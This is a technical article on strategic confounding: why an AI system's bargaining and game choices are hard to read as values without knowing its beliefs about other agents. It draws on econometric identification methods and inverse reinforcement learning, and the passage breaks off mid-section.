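# Strategic confounding when inferring an AI system's values from its choices among other agents

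## Why choices among other agents are hard to read as values

Strategic confounding is mistaking the effect of an agent's predictions about others for an effect of its preferences, or the reverse. It can arise whenever an observer tries to infer what an agent wants from how it bargains, trades or plays a game. A seller who asks a low price may be generous, or may expect the buyer to reject a higher one. Economists have long dealt with this problem in experiments on how people divide money. The problem matters for AI safety because researchers now study the values of language models in much the same way, and because developers are deploying those models as agents whose decisions affect people and other AI systems.

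A behavioural value evaluation infers a model's values from its choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the tasks they chose. One experiment offered a short or a long batch of the same work. The models chose the short batch more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the models are averse to tedium. Other evaluations also fit a utility to each outcome, a number chosen so that the model tends to pick outcomes with higher numbers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted, on average, 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting.

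No other agent acts in these tests. A model that picks ten temperature conversions over twenty gets ten, so its preference is easy to infer from its choice, but it still has to be inferred. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) sets out what philosophers of economics call the argument from belief, which holds that a choice reveals a preference only to someone who also knows what the chooser believed. In one of Beck's examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste after mistaking it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what Sam chooses to eat next.

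Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually avoid the difficulty by assuming that the chooser knows all the relevant facts about the options. That assumption is hard to make in a game, where the result of each option depends on what someone else will do. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) used games as an especially vivid illustration of why economists need to appeal to mental states they do not observe.

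### Preferences, beliefs and best responses

An agent's preference is how it ranks outcomes, written as a utility function over what it and others receive. The function may depend only on the agent's own payoff, or it may include a social preference, which gives weight to other parties' payoffs or to the gap between payoffs. A belief about an opponent is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to another party's possible actions. "Opponent" here includes partners and customers as well as rivals.

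The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. The agent's best response is the action with the highest expected utility, given its beliefs about the other agents. An observer usually sees only the action and has to infer both the agent's utilities and its beliefs from it.

### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

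In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A proposer who cares only about money and expects the responder to accept any positive amount should offer the smallest sum the rules allow, but people commonly offer much more. Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008), in *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, point out that this could be because proposers care about something besides their own money or because they expect responders to reject low offers.

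*Nonparametric Utility Theory in Strategic Settings*, by Castillo, Cross and Freer, treats an offer as a lottery that pays either the proposed split or nothing. The chance of getting the split is however likely the proposer believes the responder is to accept.

Suppose a proposer has 10 units to split and can offer the responder 2 or 5. The proposer cares only about its own payoff. It is sure the responder would accept 5, but thinks the probability that the responder would accept 2 is 0.3. An accepted offer of 2 leaves the proposer 8 units, so the expected utility of offering 2 is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The expected utility of offering 5 is 5, so the proposer offers 5.

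Another proposer dislikes being ahead. Its utility is its own payoff minus 0.6 times the gap between the two payoffs, and it thinks the responder would accept 2 with probability 0.9. If the responder accepts, the proposer gets 8 and the gap is 6, so its utility is 8 − 3.6 = 4.4. The expected utility of offering 2 is therefore 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96. The even split has no gap and is worth 5, so this proposer also offers 5, even though it thinks the responder would probably accept 2.

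The same arithmetic shows that many combinations of beliefs and values can lead to an even offer. If *p* is the believed chance that the responder accepts 2, and *w* is the weight on the gap, the even split is the best response whenever *p*(8 − 6*w*) is less than 5. When *w* is zero, this requires *p* to be below 0.625, but when *w* is above 0.5, it holds for every *p*. Observing one even offer therefore rules out some combinations of *p* and *w* but leaves many others possible, which is a simple case of a problem that econometricians have studied in general form.

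In the dictator game, the responder cannot reject the offer, so the proposer's belief about the responder no longer affects the choice. The self-interested proposer now gives nothing and keeps 10. For the proposer who dislikes being ahead, keeping everything is worth 10 − 6 = 4, giving 2 is worth 4.4 and giving 5 is worth 5, so it still gives 5.

| Situation | Self-interested proposer | Proposer who dislikes being ahead |
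|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, with the beliefs above | Offers 5 | Offers 5 |
| Ultimatum game, certain that the responder will accept 2 | Offers 2 | Offers 5 |
| Dictator game | Gives 0 | Gives 5 |

In *Bargaining by Children*, Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003) used this contrast to divide proposals into two components. The fairness component is what the proposer offers in the dictator game, and the strategic component is whatever the proposer adds when the responder can refuse. They cite an earlier study by Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, in which proposals came to 46% of the money in the ultimatum game and 22% in the dictator game. That difference is too large for fairness alone to explain.

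The dictator game measures only preferences. The second proposer is optimistic about responders, but neither game shows this, because the proposer would have offered 5 whatever it believed. Finding out what it believes about responders requires another method.

A responder's choices are easier to interpret because the offer has already been made and, as Castillo and colleagues observe, no uncertainty remains. A responder who turns down 2 units out of 10 gives up 2 units to avoid an 8–2 split. If its utility is its own payoff minus some weight times the amount by which it is behind, that weight must be more than one third. Strategic confounding therefore depends on an agent's position in the game, not merely on the presence of another party.

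A proposer's offers are also ambiguous in richer negotiations. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, started from bargaining experiments in which people often offered more than the other side needed to accept. Those people may have misjudged the responder, or they may have liked being generous. Ficici and Pfeffer warned that unless a model of their behaviour separates these explanations, its parameters will represent "some amalgam of these various factors".

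### Cooperative agents that look selfish

An observer who can mistake caution for kindness can also make the opposite error of seeing selfishness in a cooperative agent that expects others to exploit it. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A purely self-interested player does better by defecting, whatever it expects the other to do.

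In *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, Hashidate (2026) defines a player's utility as its own payoff plus a weight times the other player's. With a weight of one half and the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to a player, defecting against a cooperator 5, mutual defection 3, and cooperating with a defector 2.5. If the player thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.8, cooperating has an expected utility of 5.3 and defecting 4.6, so it cooperates. If it puts the probability at 0.2, the expected utilities are 3.2 and 3.4, so it defects, as the selfish player does. Its choice switches at a probability of one third, even though its concern for the other player stays the same.

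The pessimism can be correct. Two such players will both cooperate if they expect cooperation from each other and both defect if they expect defection, so either expectation comes true. Hashidate proves a more general version in which players do not know how altruistic their opponents are. If the loss from being exploited is greater than the gain from exploiting, a fully cooperative equilibrium and a fully uncooperative one can both exist with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruism varies among players. Two groups with the same values could therefore behave in opposite ways.

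Whether defection by an altruist points to pessimism depends on the payoffs. If the reward for mutual cooperation falls from 4 to 3 and the payoff for mutual defection falls from 2 to 1, the same player, still with a weight of one half, defects against someone it expects to cooperate (5 versus 4.5) and cooperates with someone it expects to defect (2.5 versus 1.5). In the second case, it gives up 1 unit to give the other player 4, which even a moderate altruist will find worthwhile.

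Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, note that a language model may cooperate because it cares about the other player, because reciprocating brings later gains, or because it misjudges its opponent, and that it may appear selfish because it fails to plan ahead. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation rates in the repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% across models, but these rates may not rank the models by benevolence. One model cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth and last, which looks more like reciprocity for the sake of later gains than concern for its partner.

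### When the distinction matters

An agent's best response changes when its opponents change and it knows they have, but its preferences carry over. The middle row of the table above shows why this matters in practice. A tester who runs the self-interested proposer against demanding responders will see many even splits and may certify the system as fair. If the same system then faces customers who accept whatever they are first offered, and it learns this about them, its offers will drop to 2. A tester can also make the opposite mistake, attributing the second proposer's even splits to fear of rejection and wrongly expecting it to take advantage of weak counterparts.

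People who study strategic behaviour estimate agents' utilities for prediction and for counterfactual analysis, which asks what the same agents would do under conditions nobody has yet observed. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) describes recovering hidden utilities as key for both.

The two diagnoses also call for different repairs. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) presents a method that combines a model's reported beliefs with a utility estimated from its choices, in order to attribute losses to either factual error or misaligned preferences. The distinction is sharper in games. An altruistic agent that defects out of unwarranted pessimism needs better information about its partners, but better information would help the self-interested proposer identify which responders will accept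 an offer of 2.

How far a preference carries over to new settings is an empirical question. Economists call a parameter structural when it stays the same under a class of interventions, and *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2023) adds that the class need not include every intervention. Swapping one responder for another is a mild intervention, but rewriting a language model's instructions or training it further may change its preferences as well as its beliefs. Abels and colleagues found that preferences estimated from standard elicitation tasks did not consistently predict how models played in social dilemmas, so a utility function fitted in one setting needs to be tested in the next.

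A firm that runs a purchasing agent with the same few suppliers every month, and wants to know only how often the agent closes a deal, can count the deals. It does not need to know whether the agent's offers come from fairness or from caution, and finding out would require extra assumptions. But the count predicts future deals only if both the suppliers and the agent's beliefs stay the same. Suppose the self-interested proposer reads the records of other negotiations and raises its estimate that a responder will accept 2 out of 10 from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected payoff from offering 2 is now 5.6, more than the 5 from an even split, so the proposer stops offering 5 although no responder has changed. Testers of a general-purpose model can rarely rely on such a count, because they have to predict how the model will treat counterparts who took no part in the test.

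## When econometrics can separate payoffs from beliefs

Data identify an agent's preferences and beliefs if only one combination of the two could have produced the data. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choices in every situation observed, and more observations of the same situations will not separate them. Econometricians have worked out which extra data or assumptions will separate them. They have mostly applied this work to firms, which economists usually assume want to maximize profit. Someone studying an AI system's values cannot assume its preferences in this way, so some methods that work well for firms carry over only partly.

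### Several explanations for one choice

Two parties each choose whether to join a project. If both join, each gets 8. A party that joins alone gets 0, and a party that stays out gets 5 whatever the other does. An agent believes that the other party will join with probability *p*, and it puts a weight *a* on the other's payoff. The expected utility of joining minus that of staying out is then 8*p*(1 + *a*) − 5. The other party's 5 for staying out does not appear in this formula because the agent's choice does not affect it.

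Real agents sometimes pick the worse option, so econometric models usually include a quantal response, a rule under which an agent picks better options more often but not always. The most common is the logit rule. For two options, it sets the log-odds of joining (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of joining to the probability of staying out) equal to the advantage of joining multiplied by the agent's choice precision, *λ*. An agent with zero precision chooses at random, and one with very high precision nearly always takes the better option.

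A selfish optimist (*p* = 0.9, *a* = 0) and an altruistic pessimist (*p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5) both have an advantage of 2.2 from joining, and with a precision of 1 both join 90% of the time. So does every other agent with that precision for which *p*(1 + *a*) = 0.9. If the observer does not know the precision either, even more agents fit the same choices. For example, a selfish agent with *p* = 0.7625 has an advantage of only 1.1 from joining, but with a precision of 2 it also joins 90% of the time.

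A tester can distinguish the optimist from the pessimist by telling both that the other party joins with probability 0.6, provided both believe it. The selfish optimist then expects a payoff 0.2 lower from joining than from staying out, and it joins 45% of the time. The altruistic pessimist already held this belief, so it still joins 90% of the time.

The same structure appears whenever an agent and its opponent each have two actions. Let *G*₁ be the agent's gain from acting if the opponent acts, *G*₀ its gain if the opponent does not, and *B* the probability it gives to the opponent acting. Its expected gain is

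*G*₀ + *B*(*G*₁ − *G*₀).

In the joint project, *G*₀ is −5 and *G*₁ is 3 + 8*a*. Aguirregabiria (2019), in *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition*, uses an equation of this form to work out how much choices can reveal. If the researcher knows the distribution of the random influences on choice and can infer the expected gain from choice frequencies, each market condition gives only one number, the expected gain, but the equation has three unknowns. Observing more conditions does not help by itself, because each may come with new payoffs and a new belief.

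*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) makes the point with an ultimatum game example from a 2002 article, *Identification of decision rules in experiments on simple games of proposal and response*. Some proposers maximise their own payoff, and others maximise the product of the two players' payoffs, which Manski describes as a strong form of fairness. Each kind of proposer may hold any of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer, making six types in all. The table shows the share of the money that each type offers.

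| Belief about the chance of acceptance | Maximises own payoff | Maximises the product of payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 to 1 as the offer goes from nothing to half | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from nothing to half | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rises from 0 to 1 as the offer goes from nothing to everything | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, and they include proposers of both kinds. An offer of a quarter or two thirds would reveal the proposer's kind, but only because the list has so few types. A selfish proposer who thought that responders reject any offer below two thirds would also offer two thirds.

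Choices can still narrow the possibilities. In the joint project, *p* cannot exceed 1, so an agent with a precision of 1 that joins 90% of the time must have a weight of at least −0.1 on the other's payoff. This rules out serious spite without any assumption about beliefs. *Inferring decision processes from economic experiments* takes this approach to games of proposal and response. Its method drops the assumption that subjects have correct expectations. It generally cannot determine exactly how common each type of decision maker is, but it gives informative bounds.

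### Changing only the agent's own payoffs

A tester can separate beliefs from preferences without telling the agent anything about its opponent. Suppose the tester changes the agent's own payoffs in private, so that the other party does not know and the agent knows that it does not know. Let *x* be what the agent gets if both join and *s* what it gets by staying out. The other party's payoffs stay as they were. The log-odds of joining are then

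*λ*[*p*(*x* + 8*a*) − *s*].

Raising *s* by 1 lowers the log-odds of joining by *λ*, which gives the agent's precision. Lowering *x* by 1 lowers them by *λp*, and dividing this by the precision gives the belief. The tester can then solve for *a* from the original joining rate. The method works because the agent is sure to get *s* if it stays out, but if it joins, it gets *x* only if the other party joins too, so its sensitivity to *x* depends on how likely it thinks the other party is to join.

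| Situation | Selfish optimist joins | Altruistic pessimist joins |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 90% | 90% |
| Both told that the other joins with probability 0.6 | 45% | 90% |
| Own payoff from staying out raised from 5 to 6 | 77% | 77% |
| Own payoff if both join lowered from 8 to 6 | 60% | 73% |

The two agents respond in the same way to a better outside option because they have the same precision. When the payoff from joint success falls by 2, the optimist's log-odds fall by 1.8 and the pessimist's by 1.2, twice their beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6.

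The inference depends on beliefs staying fixed when the payoff changes. Suppose the altruistic pessimist suspects that the other party has heard about the lower payoff and will be warier of joining, so the pessimist's belief falls from 0.6 to 0.54. Its joining rate then drops to 60%, the same as the optimist's, and the tester will wrongly conclude that it is selfish and started with a belief of 0.9. An agent may also treat a change in its own payoffs as a clue that the other party's payoffs have changed. The formula also assumes that utility rises in proportion to the agent's own payoff. If extra units matter less to an agent that already has many, a weak response to *x* may be due to that rather than to pessimism.

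### Assuming that beliefs are correct

In studies of firms, researchers can rarely change payoffs at will, so they usually assume equilibrium beliefs, which match how the other parties actually behave. They measure how often the other party joins and use that frequency as *p*. If the other party joins 60% of the time, they conclude that an agent with a precision of 1 that joins 90% of the time has *a* = 0.5. This is correct for the altruistic pessimist, but the selfish optimist gets the same score because the researchers mistake its overconfidence about the other party for concern for that party.

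Manski says such assumptions are often "implausible in the extreme". People trying to learn how others behave have limited data and must make assumptions, just as economists do, and economists often disagree about the answer. In his example from education, young people ignore their own ability when they estimate how much further schooling will raise their earnings. A researcher who wrongly assumes that they take ability into account may conclude from their choices that they don't care about the returns to schooling. Manski proposes asking people for their expectations as probabilities and combining the answers with data on choices.

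The assumption of equilibrium beliefs is easier to defend once people have had time to learn. Aguirregabiria describes a study by Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes of the British electricity market after deregulation. In the first year, bids differed widely between firms, and firms changed them often and by large amounts. The range of bids then narrowed, and after three years they were very stable. Demand and costs hardly changed over this period, so Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes attributed the changes in bids to firms learning about their rivals.

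*Firms' Beliefs and Learning* (Aguirregabiria and Jeon, 2018) explains how researchers can use such a pattern. They estimate payoffs from a part of the data where beliefs are plausibly correct, such as a settled period, and then use those payoffs to infer beliefs in the rest. This requires payoffs to be the same in both parts, but a language model's payoffs may differ if its instructions or training changed in between.

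An analyst can misjudge players' payoffs even when the players' beliefs are correct, if the game has more than one equilibrium. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities are a quantal response to the others' actual choice probabilities. For two selfish players with a precision of 1, the joint project has three such equilibria, with joining rates of 90%, about 79% and just under 1%. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset play the first and half the last. An analyst who pools them will see players who join 45% of the time, with partners who do the same. A selfish player with a belief of 0.45 would join less often than that, so the analyst will infer a weight of about one third on the other's payoff, although every player is selfish. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) lists multiple equilibria in the data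 among the main obstacles to identification in games.

### Changing only what the opponent is expected to do

An exclusion restriction is the assumption that some variable affects what an agent expects its opponent to do but not the agent's own payoffs. Aguirregabiria gives the example of two firms that each choose a high or a low price. If a rival's wage bill rises, the firm's revenue and costs at any given pair of prices stay the same, so any change in its pricing must come from a change in what it expects the rival to charge.

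In the joint project, a tester could vary what the other party gets by staying out. Suppose there are three levels, and the agent expects the other party to join less often as staying out becomes more attractive. The selfish agent's estimate of the probability that the other party joins falls from 0.9 to 0.75 to 0.6, and the altruist's falls from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4. Both agents then join 90%, 73% and 45% of the time, so the tester still can't distinguish them by their choices.

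The exercise still reveals the relative sizes of the changes in an agent's belief. The change in an agent's log-odds between two levels is the change in its belief multiplied by 8*λ*(1 + *a*). Dividing one such change by another cancels this unknown factor. For both agents, the belief falls half as far between the first two levels as between the first and the last. Aguirregabiria derives the same kind of ratio for firms, using at least three values of the rival's cost.

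Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games When Players' Beliefs Are Not in Equilibrium*, study games in which a firm's choices today affect its later profits. They show that an exclusion restriction makes the assumption of equilibrium beliefs testable. If an agent's beliefs are correct, the changes in belief inferred from its choices must be in the same proportions as the changes in the opponent's actual behaviour. Suppose the other party in the joint project actually joins 60%, 55% and 40% of the time at the three levels. The drop from the first level to the second is a quarter of the drop from the first to the third. The beliefs inferred for the two agents do not change in that proportion, so the researcher can reject the hypothesis of correct beliefs for both.

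If the true rates are 60%, 50% and 40%, both agents pass the test, although only the altruist's beliefs are correct. The selfish agent overestimates the other party at every level, but it passes because each of its beliefs is one and a half times the true rate, which preserves the proportions. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of correct beliefs, whereas failing it is strong evidence that the beliefs are wrong or that the exclusion restriction does not hold.

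To recover the payoffs and beliefs themselves, a researcher has to know some of the beliefs. Aguirregabiria and Magesan prove that an exclusion restriction is enough if the researcher also has reliable estimates of beliefs at several values of the excluded variable. These estimates may come from people's reported beliefs or from an assumption that beliefs are correct at those values. According to 2012 seminar slides, two values were enough in an earlier draft.

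The joint project shows why two levels can be enough. Suppose the other party joins 60% of the time at the first level and 40% at the last, and the researcher assumes that the agent knows this. Between those levels, the agent's log-odds of joining fall by 2.4 and its belief falls by 0.2, so the log-odds change by 12 for each unit of belief. Extending this line to a belief of zero gives log-odds of −5. An agent that expects to be alone loses 5 by joining, so its precision must be 1. Then 8(1 + *a*) = 12, so *a* = 0.5, and the joining rate at the middle level implies a belief of 0.5. These estimates are all correct for the altruist. The selfish agent's data give the same estimates, but its beliefs at the two chosen levels were 0.9 and 0.6, so the researcher again wrongly infers altruism.

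Aguirregabiria and Magesan applied their method to McDonald's and Burger King's choices of where to open restaurants in the early years of the British fast-food industry. Their exclusion restriction was that a rival's network of restaurants in the previous year does not directly affect a firm's profit this year. The firm's own earlier network does, because it has already paid to open those restaurants and new ones are cheaper to open near existing ones. They also assumed that a firm has correct beliefs about markets close to its rival's existing network, but left its beliefs about more distant markets unrestricted.

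In the raw data, Burger King was much less likely to open a restaurant where it already had several, but the number of McDonald's restaurants made a negligible difference. McDonald's did respond to the number of Burger King restaurants. According to Aguirregabiria, standard equilibrium models of firms selling competing products cannot explain this pattern. Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence of biased beliefs. When they assumed beliefs were correct, their estimates of how much competition affects profits were substantially closer to zero.

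This kind of understatement arises when beliefs respond too little to changes in the other party's behaviour. Suppose the other party's joining rate rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but a selfish agent's belief rises only from 0.7 to 0.8. If the true effect is 8 per unit of belief, the agent's log-odds rise by 0.8. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs divides 0.8 by 0.3 and estimates an effect of 2.7, a third of the true value. The agent then appears to care little about what the other party does, when it has actually underestimated how much the other party's behaviour changed.

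Xie (2018), in *Inference in Games Without Nash Equilibrium*, found a similar error in China. McDonald's and KFC choose how many outlets to keep open at night, and KFC underestimated McDonald's opening hours in high-income areas. KFC tended to extend its hours when it expected McDonald's to do so, but the estimate of this response was not statistically significant when Xie assumed that beliefs were correct.

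Xie's method relies on the two chains having different numbers of outlets, and so different numbers of possible actions, rather than on a variable such as a rival's costs. If an agent in the joint project could contribute nothing, half or everything while the other party had only two options, an observer would see two independent choice frequencies that both depended on the same belief. Combining them eliminates the belief and leaves a relation that involves only payoffs. Data from markets with different numbers of outlets narrow the payoffs further. The main difficulty is that firms choose how many outlets to have, possibly for reasons that also affect their opening hours, and Xie's method includes a correction for this.

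Exclusion restrictions need particular care when the agent may have social preferences, because a change in the opponent's payoffs can then matter to the agent directly. Aguirregabiria and Xie (2021) show in *Identification of Non-Equilibrium Beliefs in Games of Incomplete Information Using Experimental Data* that experimenters can test for correct beliefs by varying other players' monetary payoffs while holding a player's own constant. But they set out to identify preferences for money. Raising the other party's reward for joint success from 8 to 10 changes the payoffs of an agent with *a* = 0.5, though not those of a selfish agent.

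Varying the other party's payoff from staying out avoids this problem if the agent simply adds a fraction of that party's payoff to its own, because the agent's choice does not affect what the other party gets by staying out. The problem remains if the agent dislikes gaps between payoffs. Suppose the other party's payoff from staying out falls from 5 to 4, and it stays out. If the agent joins alone, it is now behind by 4 instead of 5. If it also stays out, it is ahead by 1 instead of level. Joining alone therefore adds 3 to the gap instead of 5, so the agent may join more often even if its belief has not changed. Whether the variable works thus depends on which kind of social preference the agent has, and that may be what the tester wants to know.

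### Knowing payoffs or costs

If a researcher knows an agent's payoffs from another source, only its beliefs remain unknown. Aguirregabiria shows that data on both revenue and costs identify a firm's beliefs, provided that the rival's action affects the firm's profit. Otherwise, the firm's beliefs do not affect its choices and cannot be inferred from those choices. Revenue data alone are not enough in his pricing example, because for any belief, some cost would make the observed price the best choice. Tests for collusion have the same weakness, since almost any price can look competitive if the researcher is free to assume the right costs.

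Aguirregabiria describes an application by Hortaçsu and Puller to the Texas electricity spot market, where suppliers trade with one another. Each firm bids a schedule of how much power it will supply at each price. Hortaçsu and Puller had detailed data on the firms' marginal costs, so they could calculate what each firm would bid in equilibrium and compare this with its actual bids. Large firms' bids were close to a best response. Small firms bid schedules that were much too steep, and supplied little power even when selling more would have been profitable.

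Without the cost data, an observer might have concluded that the small firms' electricity was expensive to produce. The data rule this out, but they do not show why the firms bid badly. Drawing on interviews with traders, Hortaçsu and Puller attributed the bad bids to a relative lack of strategic ability in the small firms' bidding departments. These mistakes caused a greater loss of efficiency than the large firms' market power.

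If a firm is trying to maximise profit, knowing its costs comes close to knowing its preferences. In an experiment with an AI system, the tester knows every monetary payoff but not how much weight the system puts on other parties. Treating the system's own monetary payoffs as its utility means assuming that it is selfish. An analyst who did this in the joint project would infer a belief of 0.9 for both agents and mistake the altruistic pessimist for an optimist. The tester could instead measure *a* in a dictator game and solve for *p*, but Abels and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a language model's preferences carry over reliably from one game to another.

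### Restricting what agents can believe

Some models allow incorrect beliefs but only of certain kinds. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player does not reason strategically, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the related cognitive hierarchy model, each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. Once the researcher specifies how level-0 players behave, the payoffs determine the beliefs at every higher level, which leaves far fewer unknowns.

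Aguirregabiria and Jeon explain how Goldfarb and Xiao used a cognitive hierarchy model to study firms' entry into local American telephone markets. The same average rate of entry could mean that competition hurts profits a lot and managers reason only a few steps ahead, or that competition hurts profits less and managers reason further ahead. These explanations imply different amounts of variation in entry within a market. Level-0 managers ignore competitors and usually enter, level-1 managers expect everyone else to enter and usually stay out, and more sophisticated managers enter at rates in between. Little variation among the firms in a market therefore suggests sophisticated managers.

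*An empirical model of non-equilibrium behavior in games* (Kline, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for identifying a more flexible model, in which people may reason in several ways and the same person may not always reason the same way.

These methods depend heavily on the assumptions about level 0. Studies of firms usually assume that a level-0 firm behaves like a monopolist, while many laboratory studies assume that level-0 players choose at random. Aguirregabiria and Jeon note that the assumption can have important effects on a model's predictions. It can also change an agent's apparent values. Suppose a level-1 agent with a precision of 1 joins the project 90% of the time. If level-0 players choose at random, the agent believes that *p* is 0.5, and its weight on the other's payoff must be 0.8, which is strong altruism. If level-0 players always join, the agent believes that *p* is 1,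 and the weight must be −0.1, which is slight spite.

Rationalizability is a weaker restriction, which requires only that every player best-responds to some belief, that every player knows this about the others, and so on. Aguirregabiria and Jeon report Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer's result that this restriction can bound some payoffs but cannot exactly identify preferences and beliefs from choices. In the joint project, it does not help at all when both players are selfish and always pick the better option. Joining is the best response to a partner who joins, and staying out is the best response to one who stays out, so any belief between 0 and 1 is rationalizable.

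### Errors that can explain anything

The calculations so far have used the logit rule, which limits how an agent can make mistakes. Without such limits, an agent's choices may reveal nothing about its preferences or beliefs. A quantal response model adds a random error to the expected utility of each action, and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Researchers normally require these errors to average zero, but this does not guarantee that an agent usually chooses the better action.

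Errors that average zero can still make an agent choose the worse option most of the time. Take a selfish agent that thinks the other party will join the project with probability only 0.1, so that joining lowers its expected utility by 4.2. Suppose the error added to the utility of joining is +5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1, and that staying out has no error. These errors average zero, yet the agent joins 90% of the time. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) uses a construction of this kind to make an agent choose the worse of two options as often as one likes.

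Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that in any game with finitely many players and actions, any behaviour that gives every action some chance of occurring is a quantal response equilibrium for some error distributions. This holds even if the errors on different actions must be independent, or if they must have the same distribution. Requiring both, as the logit rule does, excludes some behaviour.

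Quantal response equilibrium had become popular for fitting experimental data well, but Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game is uninformative unless the researcher has independent reasons to restrict the errors. Choices in one game may therefore contain no information about payoffs the researcher does not already know, whereas in the earlier examples a joining rate of 90% at least ruled out some combinations of belief and altruism.

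Fairly mild restrictions recover some of the information. Goeree and colleagues propose that an agent should choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, and should choose an action more often when that action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same. Under the first condition, an agent that joins the project more than half the time must expect to gain by joining, so *p*(1 + *a*) must be above 0.625. That excludes the selfish agent with a belief of 0.1, but not the selfish optimist or the altruistic pessimist.

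Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across games that differ only in their payoffs, assuming that the errors have the same distribution in all of them. For example, if one action's expected payoff rises and the others do not change, players should not choose it less often. The evidence that the error distribution stays the same is mixed. Haile and colleagues cite a study of the traveller's dilemma game in which a single error distribution explained how behaviour changed with payoffs. They also cite a formal test that rejected a fixed distribution, and other studies in which the best-fitting distribution changed with the size of the payoffs or as players gained experience.

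The private changes in payoffs described earlier could mislead the tester if they also change how precisely the system chooses. When the payoff from joint success falls from 8 to 6, the altruistic pessimist should join 73% of the time. But if the lower stakes make it less careful, so that its precision drops from 1 to 0.4, it will join 60% of the time, just like the selfish optimist. The tester can check for this by again varying the payoff from staying out, this time at the lower stakes. Raising that payoff by 1 should reduce the log-odds of joining by 1 if precision has not changed, but by only 0.4 if precision has dropped to 0.4.

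## Inference methods that include a model of the opponent

Computer scientists usually approach this problem through inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a numerical score for what it is trying to achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that researchers often want the reward, and not just a copy of the behaviour, when a system has to outperform the people it learns from, work in a new environment or be interpretable. Researchers commonly assume that the agent is noisily rational, picking each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the logit rule.

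Many rewards can fit even a single agent's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour look rational, as Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) point out in *Computational Rationalization*. Observing the agent in several tasks reduces this ambiguity, which is the approach of *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). When other agents are present, the value of an action also depends on what the agent expects them to do.

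### Treating other agents as part of the environment

The simplest way to extend a single-agent method to several agents is to apply it to each one and treat the others as part of its environment. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) describes an earlier traffic-routing method that worked this way.

In the joint project from the previous section, each party gets 8 if both join, 0 if it joins alone and 5 if it stays out. The selfish optimist, who has a precision of 1 and thinks the other party will join with probability 0.9, joins 90% of the time. An analyst who leaves the other party out of the model has to conclude that joining is worth 2.2 more to the agent than staying out. That number is 8 × 0.9 − 5, which combines the payoffs with the agent's prediction about the other party. If the agent later meets a partner it expects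 to join only 20% of the time, the advantage of joining becomes −3.4 and the agent joins 3% of the time, but an analyst using the inferred reward would still predict 90%.

An analyst who instead treats the other party's actual joining rate as a fixed chance misreads the optimist's overconfidence as concern for the other party. An economist who wrongly assumes equilibrium beliefs makes the same mistake.

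### Ficici and Pfeffer's negotiation study

Ficici and Pfeffer gave the agent's beliefs their own parameters. They studied a negotiation game built with Colored Trails, a framework for experiments in which players trade resources to complete a task. Each player has a piece on a four-by-four board of coloured squares and a set of coloured chips, and must give up a chip of the matching colour to move onto a square. Reaching the goal square earns 100 points, and a player who cannot reach it loses 25 points for each square of remaining distance. Unused chips are worth 10 points each.

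A proposer suggests an exchange of chips with a responder, usually choosing from 40 to 400 possible exchanges. The responder can accept, decline, or take an outside offer from another player, whose chips the proposer cannot see. In one example, the proposer is one square from the goal but lacks the blue chip it needs. It asks for the responder's blue chip and offers a chip that would let the responder move one square closer. The trade would raise the proposer's score by 115 points and the responder's by 15.

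The model describes each offer by the proposer's gain, *g*, and the responder's gain, *h*. It contains two utility functions:

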